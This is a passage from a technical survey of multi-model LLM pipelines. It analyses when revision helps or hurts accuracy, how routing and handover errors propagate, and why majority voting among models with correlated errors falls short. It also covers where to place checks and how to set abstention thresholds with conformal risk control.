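Revision lowered accuracy on the three tasks where the reviser was much weaker than the drafter. It raised accuracy on school maths, where the two were nearly equal. On competition maths, it improved the drafts, but LLaDA did slightly better without a draft. Gupta and colleagues say revision hurt accuracy on logic because Phi-2's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, so the pipeline blanked out correct words and LLaDA sometimes replaced them with worse ones.

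In *DELA*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small editor to improve drafts from another LLaDA model by inserting, deleting or regenerating words. The editor can also leave a draft unchanged. The first training stage taught it how to make edits but not when they would help. After this stage, it edited all 164 HumanEval drafts, broke 43 of the 61 correct ones and fixed none of the others, leaving 18 correct.

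After two more stages of training on the results of its edits, the editor changed only 15 drafts, 13 of them wrong, and the number of right answers rose to 70. In the critic formula, t was 13% and u was 3%. Only two of the edited drafts had been right, so the editor broke at most two, and the net gain of nine means that it fixed 9 to 11 of the 13 wrong ones. It left most wrong drafts alone and mostly edited ones it could fix. The rates for all drafts may therefore be very different from the rates for the drafts that the critic flags, and a developer should measure f and b on the flagged drafts.

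Revision by a diffusion model can also work well. In *Speculative Correction*, Chen, Wu and Kawaguchi (2026) had LLaDA2.1-flash write quick, rough drafts and then revise them in full. On GSM8K, revision raised accuracy from 67.7% to 89.9%, correcting 248 wrong answers and spoiling one correct answer. When the same model wrote answers in its usual way, it took longer and scored 84.8%.

Results were weaker when a smaller model wrote the drafts. The pair scored 75.2% on GSM8K in 14.3 seconds per question, compared with 70.3% in 12.9 seconds for the small model alone and 84.8% in 19.5 seconds for the large one. A random mix of the two models would score about 73.4% in the same time, so revision was slightly better than mixing. But a user who could wait about five more seconds would do much better using the large model alone.

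### Revising only part of the draft

Revising only the faulty part of a draft protects the rest, provided the critic finds the right part. *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CoFiCot, which does this for ordinary language models. CoFiCot writes 40 solutions to each question and sorts questions by difficulty. For the harder questions, a scoring model rates each step, as in TRIM, but the language model rewrites everything from the first low-scoring step onwards, since later steps may depend on the mistake.

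The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with and without the sorting.

| Questions revised | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 41.2% |
| All | 88.5% | 45.1% |
| Only the harder ones | 91.8% | 47.9% |

Revising every draft slightly lowered accuracy on the easier test and raised it on the harder one, as the break-even formula would predict. In a separate comparison, a better step-scoring model raised accuracy on MATH by 6.6 points, so accuracy depends heavily on the quality of outside feedback.

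Revising a whole answer at once can work better than revising it in parts. In one test, Chen and colleagues had the diffusion model revise its drafts in chunks of 64 tokens, and it scored 87.2% on GSM8K, compared with 89.9% when it revised the whole answer at once. On programming and competition maths, the scores were too close to show which method was better.

### Keeping the earlier draft

The simplest safeguard is for the software to return the draft unchanged when the critic finds no fault. Telling the reviser to preserve the draft is a weaker safeguard, because the model can still make a mistake while rewriting. For example, a prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to "maintain the original logic" if the critique found no errors, but still asks for a new solution. One of Zhang's tests instead used explicit "keep" and "change" decisions, with "keep"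 as the usual default. OLMo-3-7B kept nearly all of its GSM8K answers and its score stayed at 533 out of 1,319, so the rule prevented harm but the extra call didn't improve the score.

Another rule is to keep the old draft unless the new one scores better. CoFiCot pools the old and new solutions, and a second scoring model picks the best 40 for the next round. If such a test accepts a share α of genuine repairs and a share β of breaks, final accuracy is

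a′ = a(1 − uβb) + (1 − a)tαf.

Scoring both versions and keeping the better one can undo a bad revision, but the pipeline has already used compute to produce it. A critic that decides whether to revise beforehand saves that compute. A pipeline can use both, with the critic choosing which drafts to revise and the scores determining which version to keep.

The score used to compare a draft with its revision must measure correctness. In the earlier Antarctica example, a test that rewards returning rows would rank a revision that drops the word "Antarctica" and returns thousands of orders above the correct query, which returns none. If most drafts are right, keeping the draft is safer when the two versions score about the same.

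### Limiting the number of rounds

If the repair and break rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it started above or below it. With a repair rate (f) of 30% and a break rate (b) of 5%, drafts that start at 60% accuracy reach 69% after one round and 75% after two, and eventually approach 86%. Drafts that start at 95% fall towards the same 86%.

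The repair rate tends to drop after the first round, because the remaining errors are those the reviser has already failed to fix. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no gain after the first revision. DELA's editor got 68 programs right with one round and 70 with either two or three.

More rounds of revision can also lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained versions of REIN with one, two and three cycles of reflection and correction, which had accuracies of 85.0%, 80.4% and 77.9% on GSM8K. The extra cycles made the model less likely to approve wrong drafts, but it also left more questions unanswered and made more mistakes on those it answered. One revision is therefore a sensible default, with a second only if an outside test, such as running a program, still shows a specific fault.

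## How a wrong choice affects later stages

When a controller chooses the wrong model to write a draft, the critic and the reviser may still correct it. A worked example shows how much of the lost quality they can recover.

### Following a routing error through the pipeline

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 requests, half easy and half hard. A strong model and a weak model each draft 90% of the easy requests correctly. On the hard ones, the strong model gets 70% right and the weak one 30%. A perfect controller sends the easy requests to the weak model, to save money, and the hard ones to the strong model. This gives 450 + 350 = 800 correct drafts, or 80%.

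Suppose the controller mistakenly sends 100 of the 500 hard requests to the weak variant. That variant gets 30 of them right instead of 70, so draft accuracy falls to 76%. Such mistakes are realistic, since the routers Lu and colleagues tested barely changed their choices on hard questions.

The critic flags 70% of wrong drafts (t) and 10% of right ones (u). The reviser repairs half of the wrong drafts it receives (f) and breaks a fifth of the right ones (b). With these rates, the formula for revising only flagged drafts becomes

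a′ = a(1 − 0.1 × 0.2) + (1 − a)(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35 + 0.63a.

Final accuracy is 85.4% with perfect routing and 82.9% with the routing errors, so revision reduces the loss from 4 points to 2.5. The errors also create more work, because the critic flags 244 drafts instead of 220.

The factor 0.63 is the difference between the chance that a right draft ends up right (98%) and the chance that a wrong draft does (35%). In general, final accuracy falls by 1 − ub − tf times any loss in draft accuracy. A small factor can be a bad sign, because a reviser that breaks many right drafts also narrows this difference by lowering the chance that a right draft ends up right.

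### When the critic misses the extra errors

The critic may do worse on the misrouted requests than on the others. The table shows what happens to those 100 requests as the critic's catch rate on them changes.

| Who drafts the 100 requests | Wrong drafts caught | Right after revision | Accuracy of whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong variant | 70% | 79 | 85.4% |
| Weak variant | 90% | 61 | 83.6% |
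| Weak variant | 70% | 54 | 82.9% |
| Weak variant | 30% | 40 | 81.5% |
| Weak variant | 0% | 29 | 80.4% |

If the critic catches only 30% of the wrong drafts, routing errors lower the score by 3.9 points, and revision recovers almost none of the loss. If it catches less than about 28%, revision increases the loss, because the strong variant's drafts would have improved with revision, while most of the weak variant's wrong drafts pass uncorrected.

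A controller that mistakes a hard request for an easy one at both stages may assign a weak critic as well as a weak drafter. Failures at different stages tend to occur together. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of models, 67% of failed runs had failures at two or more of the four stages it examined.

Evidence also suggests that the 30% case is pessimistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. The models detected weak models' errors more easily than strong models'. When GPT-4o filtered 64 answers to each question, the performance gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models shrank by 75.7%.

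Harder problems mainly made the checkers worse at recognising right answers and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. The false-alarm rate on hard requests is therefore probably above the 10% in the example. If it were 30%, final accuracy would be 84.0% with perfect routing and 81.6% with the routing errors. Both figures are lower than in the example, but the accuracy lost to misrouting is almost the same.

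### Choosing the wrong last reviser

If the controller chooses the wrong model for the last revision, no later stage can correct the resulting errors before they reach the user. With perfect routing, the critic in the example flags 140 wrong drafts and 80 right ones. The intended reviser repairs 70 of the wrong drafts and breaks 16 of the right ones, a net gain of 54 right answers. A poor reviser that repairs 20% of the flagged wrong drafts and breaks 50% of the flagged right ones would repair 28 and break 40, leaving accuracy at 78.8%, below the 80% of the unrevised drafts.

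The whole 6.6-point difference between the two revisers reaches the user. Adding a second critic and reviser after this stage, with the same rates as the original pair, would cut the difference to about 4.2 points.

However, the last reviser here handles only 22% of the drafts, while a bad drafter can affect any request. Which choice matters more depends on how many drafts the critic flags. In pipelines that revise everything, the reviser handles every draft, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues usually found weak revisers more harmful than weak drafters.

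Having several revisers vote can protect against one bad choice. But Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that copies of the last stage cannot mask an error they all receive from the same earlier stage.

### Errors that become harder to find

An error can also become harder to detect as later stages build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this in a pipeline that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher stage extracts figures, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a short report, and a reviewer checks it for consistency. Each stage sees only the text from the stage before.

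Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts of money and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. After each stage, GPT-4o judged whether anything looked suspicious, without access to the accounts, and a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
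| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In one example, the researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the analysis as sound. Most of the fall in error detection happens at the analyst and writer stages, which transform the figures, and the reviewer changes little.

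Some of the fall may occur because later stages sometimes leave out the altered figure, while the rates still count all 346 errors at every stage. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 60.7% of the errors were still in the final report. The paper counts the 23.7% that both methods missed at the end as surviving errors, but some of them may have already disappeared.

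In a short pipeline, the critic reads the draft itself, so its situation is closest to the first row of the table. The decline matters more when several stages rework a result before anything checks it. A weak model that extracts figures at the start can then introduce errors that a strong reviewer at the end cannot detect.

### Where errors start and how often later stages recover

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) traces wrong answers through pipelines with a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner drafts a complete answer, the executor reads it and solves the question again, and the critic reviews the result. Barrak assigned three models to these roles in eight arrangements and tested the pipelines on multiple-choice questions.

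The table shows the share of answers that were wrong after the planner and at the end. The final figures come from the accuracy Barrak gives for each arrangement.

| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% → 16.0% | 11.0% → 5.9% | 28.6% → 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% → 11.0% | 3.9% → 2.4% | 22.0% → 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% → 7.2% | 0.8% → 1.0% | 15.2% → 15.2% |

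(Barrak gives two accuracies for one LogiQA arrangement. The table uses the one that corresponds to a whole number of questions.)

Later stages removed 61% of GPT-4o's errors on AGIEval but 16% on LogiQA. They removed almost none of Gemini's errors, perhaps because Gemini was the strongest model and the others could rarely improve on it.

Much of the recovery came from stronger models. With GPT-4o in all three roles, 60 of the 263 final AGIEval answers were wrong. With Claude as the executor and Gemini as the critic, 24 were wrong. Gemini alone got 20 wrong, so in this case the pipeline used two more calls than its critic model needed alone and still did slightly worse.

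Barrak also reports repair rates for each role and recommends Claude as the executor because it repaired wrong answers on 10.0% of all questions, compared with 1.3% for Gemini. These percentages differ from the repair rate f, which is a share of only the wrong answers each executor received. Claude also had more to repair because it sometimes followed GPT-4o, the planner with the most errors, and Gemini never did.

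The rates match the AGIEval counts exactly, although Barrak describes them as covering all the tests. They imply that later stages repaired 179 wrong answers and spoiled 30 right ones, which accounts for the drop from 377 wrong answers after the planner to 228 at the end. At least 198 of those 228 therefore began with the planner. But Barrak attributes each error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage corrected, so even a question that none of the three models can answer counts against the planner.

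Early mistakes can also cause longer agent runs to fail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) located the decisive step in failed runs of three systems. In the two systems designed by hand, those steps clustered near the start and were closely linked to the central controller's planning and routing decisions. In the third, which generates its own team of agents, they were spread throughout the run.

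*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead focuses on what happens after the first mistake. Across 3,211 failed runs, the most common problems were failing to recover from mistakes and failing to reach a sound agreement. This is partly a matter of definition, since a run that recovers from its mistakes usually succeeds. A developer would also need to count the mistakes in successful runs to find out how much recovery matters.

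### Why multiplying stage accuracies misleads

A common shortcut for predicting a pipeline's accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. For three stages that are each right 90% of the time, this gives 0.9³, or about 73%.

Singh and colleagues, who designed Planner-as-Router, compared such predictions with real results. Their compounding ratio is

ρ = (1 − actual accuracy) / (1 − product of the stage accuracies).

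A ratio of 2 means that the pipeline fails twice as often as the product predicts.

| Models used | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed price tiers | 77.5% | 25.0% | 3.33 |
| Strongest model throughout | 43.1% | 27.8% | 1.27 |

The pipelines' actual accuracies are close, and the ratios between actual and predicted accuracy differ because the predictions do. This difference makes errors seem to compound much faster with cheap models. The predictions are also odd, since the predicted accuracy is much higher for the pipeline with cheaper models.

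Singh and colleagues call the figures preliminary for two reasons. First, they measured the stage accuracies on simple, separate tasks and used them to predict results on tasks with several connected steps. If the steps are harder when connected, the prediction is too high, even if no error spreads. Second, the two ratios come from different sets of tasks, and the one for mixed tiers is based on a pilot with only 21 tasks.

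They read a ratio above 1 as a sign that failures correlate along the chain, but correlation alone would push the ratio below 1. Suppose each of three stages is always right on easy requests and right 80% of the time on hard ones, and half the requests are hard. Each stage then averages 90%, but all three succeed on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 75.6% of requests, more than the 73% obtained by multiplying the three averages. A ratio above 1 requires stages to do worse inside the pipeline than they did alone, for example because the steps are harder or the input is worse.

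When checks in a chain tend to catch the same errors, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how many errors escape. Singh and Pawar placed a check after each of the first three stages of their pipeline, and the checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 10.6% would escape every check, but 23.1% did, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. Some of the errors that escaped dropped out along the way, so the final report contained 16.2% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to differences in how the numbers were written in the text, but the overlap between the checks must also contribute.

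Applying the revision formula to each stage in turn, with repair and break rates measured inside the pipeline, gives a better prediction than multiplying the stages' accuracies. Multiplying is correct only if no stage ever repairs a mistake and the developer measures each stage's accuracy inside the pipeline, on correct inputs. The revision formula is still approximate, because the chance of recovery can depend on which model made the mistake, as with the misrouted requests.

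Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed version called REPA in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run each question with and without a planted error and measure how much each stage's input and output change. They score four kinds of error separately, including factual mistakes and departures from the source, because one kind can turn into another. They then fit a table of numbers for each stage and chain the tables in workflow order.

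In a simplified example, if the drafter passes on 60% of a planted change and the reviser passes on half of that, 30% reaches the answer. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final effect directly. The predictions estimate how much an error changes the output, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. A developer could still use them to find the stages where a routing error would change the output most.

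### Faults at handovers

A stage may lack something it needs even when every earlier stage has done its own job well and the model never changes. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested pipelines that used the same model at every stage and varied only whether later stages had access to the original problem. In the worst case, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of a set of competition maths problems when each stage received only the previous stage's output. It solved 55.5% when every stage also received the problem, and 79.5% in a single call.

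The wording of the handover had a large effect on accuracy. In a three-stage version, Gemma lost 36.5 points when the first stage had to list the quantities in the problem. The loss fell to 7.0 points when the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them". If only one stage can see the problem again, it should be one after the point where information goes missing. In one four-stage test, showing Gemma the problem after that point raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it earlier lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

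Changing models adds further risks. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (Sharma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns written requests into layouts for chips that guide light. Some stages had to produce output in a strict format, and for models from companies other than OpenAI, the pipeline passed this work through GPT-4o. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rest, 46% of the failures in the stage that identifies a circuit's components came from GPT-4o's output. GPT-4o left components out of the list or misread which parts belonged to a larger component. Some of these errors may have occurred because GPT-4o was the weaker model, not because of the handover.

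In a second test, Sharma and colleagues gave each stage to the model with the best measured accuracy at that stage. Only the component-identification stage improved, and the share of complete designs that succeeded did not rise. The next stage, which matches components to a parts library, did worse than in any single-model pipeline. In several runs, the model at that stage tried to fit the previous model's output into a template and produced the wrong data fields.

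The measurements may also have led to the wrong choice of models. A run ended at its first serious error, so the accuracies for later stages came only from requests that had passed the earlier ones. On the largest circuits, Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score at matching components came from a single run. A developer can avoid this problem by testing every model at a stage on the same saved inputs, and then testing the combined pipeline.

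Switching models during a conversation can improve or worsen the result. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested all ordered pairs of nine models, with the first model writing the early turns of a conversation and the second writing only the last. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5 nano scored 13 points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own earlier turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost 8 points lower after GPT-5 nano than after its own. The score partly reflects how well the first model handled the early instructions, so these differences are not due only to the switch.

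In another test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. A poor earlier model could still make the last answer worse, apparently because the model that took over stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of rereading the passage. Two measures of each model, how much it helps or harms the models that follow it and how well it continues other models' work, accounted for about 70% of the variation between pairs. A developer can therefore estimate the risk for many pairs without testing them all.

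A controller that starts with too weak a model may notice the mistake and switch to a stronger one. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 500 software repairs. They switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, or from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol, at fixed points in the run. The table covers tasks that the cheaper model had not finished before the switch.

| Method | Claude: solved, cost | GPT: solved, cost |
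|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch, keeping the full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch, keeping only the edited files | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Discard everything and restart with the stronger model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

When given the full history, the stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap for Claude and 36% for GPT. For Claude, restarting from scratch was cheaper and more accurate than switching. For GPT, switching cost less than restarting, but a random mix of Luna and Sol at the same cost would have solved about 77% of the tasks, compared with 67.5% for switching. The restart figures assume that a fresh run does as well as the stronger model alone.

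Removing the weak model's history helped because the stronger model no longer had to work from its predecessor's reasoning. Keeping the history helped when the stronger model went first. Opus followed by Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks with the history and 60.9% without it. At $0.51 per task, the version with the history beat a random mix of Opus and Haiku by about 6 points. The equivalent GPT pair fell slightly below its random mix.

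Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per setting and switched models without waiting for signs of trouble, so a well-timed switch might do better. The type of work also matters. On web research, where the earlier model's findings remain useful, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8% of the quality gap, although restarting was still cheaper. A controller that can switch to a stronger model mid-task should therefore also be able to restart the task, and developers should test restarting against continuing with the full history, a summary or only the edited files.

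## Adding checks when every component can fail

The controller, drafter, critic and reviser can all be wrong, so a developer has to build a dependable pipeline from undependable parts. The traditional answer is redundancy, in which several components do the same job and the system uses the majority result. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the arithmetic in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). If each of three components is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

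3η² − 2η³.

If each of the three components is right 80% of the time and they fail independently, η is 0.2 and the formula gives a 10.4% chance that the majority is wrong, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always fail together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one component alone.

Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity and noted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" for failures to depend on one another. His analysis also allows for mistakes by the component that counts the votes. If it reports the wrong majority with probability ε, the final error is

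ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A counter that errs 5% of the time lowers the accuracy in the example from 89.6% to 85.6%. One that errs 20% of the time lowers it to 73.8%, which is worse than using a single component. A short program can count identical answers almost without error. But when the answers are paragraphs, a model may have to decide which ones agree, and its mistakes limit the whole system's accuracy.

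### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times on cheap models from different companies. It groups answers with similar meanings and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, it adds more runs, up to 13.

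If each run has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five runs is wrong 0.116% of the time, and a majority vote of 13 is wrong about once in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions on business tasks, compared with 50,000 for a single call to a cheap model.

Their own measurements contradict the independence assumption. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that the models always fail together, they found an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model. More random sampling lowered it to 0.18, and using different model families lowered it to about 0.08. They also give a limit on the error rate when errors are correlated:

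(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρp,

where ρ is the correlation and p is the error rate of one run. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million, over 1,000 times the target. The paper concludes that the design tolerates correlations of up to 0.99, but this does not follow from the formula. With 13 runs, the formula guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

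The stopping rule is also a problem because, as written, it accepts any answer that three of the first five runs share. On a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers match, that alone would let through about 1,160 errors per million, even with independent runs. Requiring four matching answers would still let through about 30 per million.

### How often models make the same mistake

Other studies have found much higher correlations than 0.08. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

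n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences.

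The strongest models also make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages. They had 27 of those errors in common, where two or three would be expected if their errors were independent.

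Voting can do worse than the best single model, because weaker models can outvote it. The table adds results from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Voters | Majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
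| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Programming | Programs by GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS | 97% | 98% |

For 98.4% of the questions in the law test, at least one model was right. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so voting often could not identify the right answer.

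Errors from versions of the same model are usually even less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For two closely related versions of Llama, the figure was 97%. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random starting point, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among programs from one model achieved about a quarter of the gain that independent errors would allow, compared with 44% for programs from different models.

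A higher effort setting may not help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Studies disagree about whether models from different companies or families make less similar mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar mistakes than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

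Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap more reliably in tests by Hossain and colleagues, where the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so an extra voter has to be accurate as well as different.

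Voting can still be worthwhile when errors overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote the same missile-launch program, but used coding agents to write 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if the versions had failed independently.

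A developer choosing a checker can measure how often it is right on questions the drafter gets wrong. This measurement is more informative than the name of the company that made the checker.

### Where a check should stand

Singh and Pawar tested where to place checks by planting wrong figures in their four-stage pipeline for reports on company accounts. A program compared the figures in the text with reference values, either once at the end or after each of the first three stages.

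| Checks | Planted errors in the final report | Reports free of planted errors | Quality score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After each of the first three stages | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The comparison somewhat understates how useful the final check could be, because there was no later stage to correct the errors it reported. A pipeline that withheld flagged reports or sent them back for correction would probably let through far fewer than 58.4%.

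Checking early is still clearly better, because errors become harder to recognise as later stages rework them. The second and third checks raised the share of planted errors caught only from 75.4% to 76.9%. If a developer can run only one check in a pipeline like this, it should come before the first stage that transforms the facts.

False alarms explain little of the lower quality score, since only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. But in 87 cases, the next stage removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. A developer can reduce this problem by putting the correct value in the next stage's instructions. These checks used prepared reference values, whereas a deployed system would have to find the right figures in the documents itself.

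In a pipeline that drafts, criticises and revises, a check on the draft can prevent needless revision, and a check after the last revision can catch correct drafts that the reviser broke. At least one check should run regardless of what the controller decides, so that one misjudgment does not give a request both a weak drafter and a weak checker.

### What an acceptance test rests on

Running code provides evidence without relying on a model to judge it, but covers only the cases tested. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had first passed 200 random tests. A program that fails 387 times in a million passes 200 such tests about 93% of the time. Passing n random tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 tests.

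Checking text against source documents can catch errors that look plausible. Without sources, five models caught between 51% and 87% of the errors that Singh and Pawar had planted in the first stage's text. They tended to miss altered dollar amounts more often than altered percentages, because a 13% change in a company's costs can look normal. Comparing the text with the sources would expose such a change, but it wouldn't show whether the source is right or whether a correct figure answers the user's question.

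A confidence score takes little compute, but a developer has to test what it means for each model and task. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found average confidence of 74–97%, while error rates ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. Althoubi found that, within one model, high answer probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. Weighting votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations tested.

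A second model can check almost any kind of output, but it may make the same mistakes as the drafter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was larger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same company.

Using a different model changes what a review finds. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Part of this difference may arise because the models report different numbers of faults.

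The instructions can also make the checker more critical. In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), the checker must assume that a proposed answer is wrong and look for a counterexample. If it finds a fault, it writes a rival answer, and a controlling model decides what to try next. On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 62.0% to 75.3% at about 22 times the cost. The model scored 74.7% at the same cost when it generated several answers and picked the best, so the checker may have contributed little.

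A sensible order is to run the output if it can run, then compare its facts with sources, and then have a model judge whatever remains. One test is seldom enough. In the SQL pipeline, for example, a query for the wrong quarter can run without errors, and only comparing it with the question would expose the mistake.

### What to do with a rejected answer

A pipeline also needs a rule for what happens after a rejection, and that rule must eventually stop the retries. ODSA, for example, allows five proposed answers and accepts the fifth without verification. This prevents endless rejections, but it leaves the answer to a difficult question unchecked.

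Escalating once to a stronger model is a reasonable first fallback if the two models make different mistakes. *EpiLens* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on labelling medical research papers, running each model five times. Depending on the task, Pro made at least one error on 42–64% of the papers that Flash had got wrong at least once. A second escalation within the same family would probably repeat many of the same errors.

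Another fallback is to return to an earlier draft. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*, Fang, Wei and Chen (2026) check after each change of model whether the new version has preserved or improved the solution. Returning to an earlier draft makes sense if it passed a test that the new one fails. If both drafts fail, the pipeline should not present the earlier one as reliable.

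The pipeline can also abstain, either by telling the user that it has no reliable answer or by passing the request to a person. Kotte gives the smallest share of requests it must withhold to meet an error target. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target for released answers is α, the minimum is

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the target is an error rate of 5% among released answers. Even a perfect test, which withholds only wrong answers, must withhold 158 of them, leaving 42 errors among 842 released answers. A real test will also withhold some right answers, so it will have to withhold more in total. If people review everything the pipeline withholds, a service with 10,000 requests a day needs enough staff for at least 1,580 reviews a day.

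### What an error-rate guarantee promises

A developer can set the threshold for releasing answers with a method called conformal risk control. Kotte's version works as follows:

1. Run the finished pipeline on questions with known answers.
2. Start with a strict confidence threshold and find the error rate among the answers it would release.
3. Add a safety margin for the size of the sample.
4. Relax the threshold until the total would exceed the target, and keep the last one that met it.

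The simplest margin, at 90% confidence, is √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of released answers. With 500 answers, it is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. With 5,000 answers, the margin falls to 1.7 points. Strict targets are hard to meet even with better margins. Kotte's best method found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and settings.

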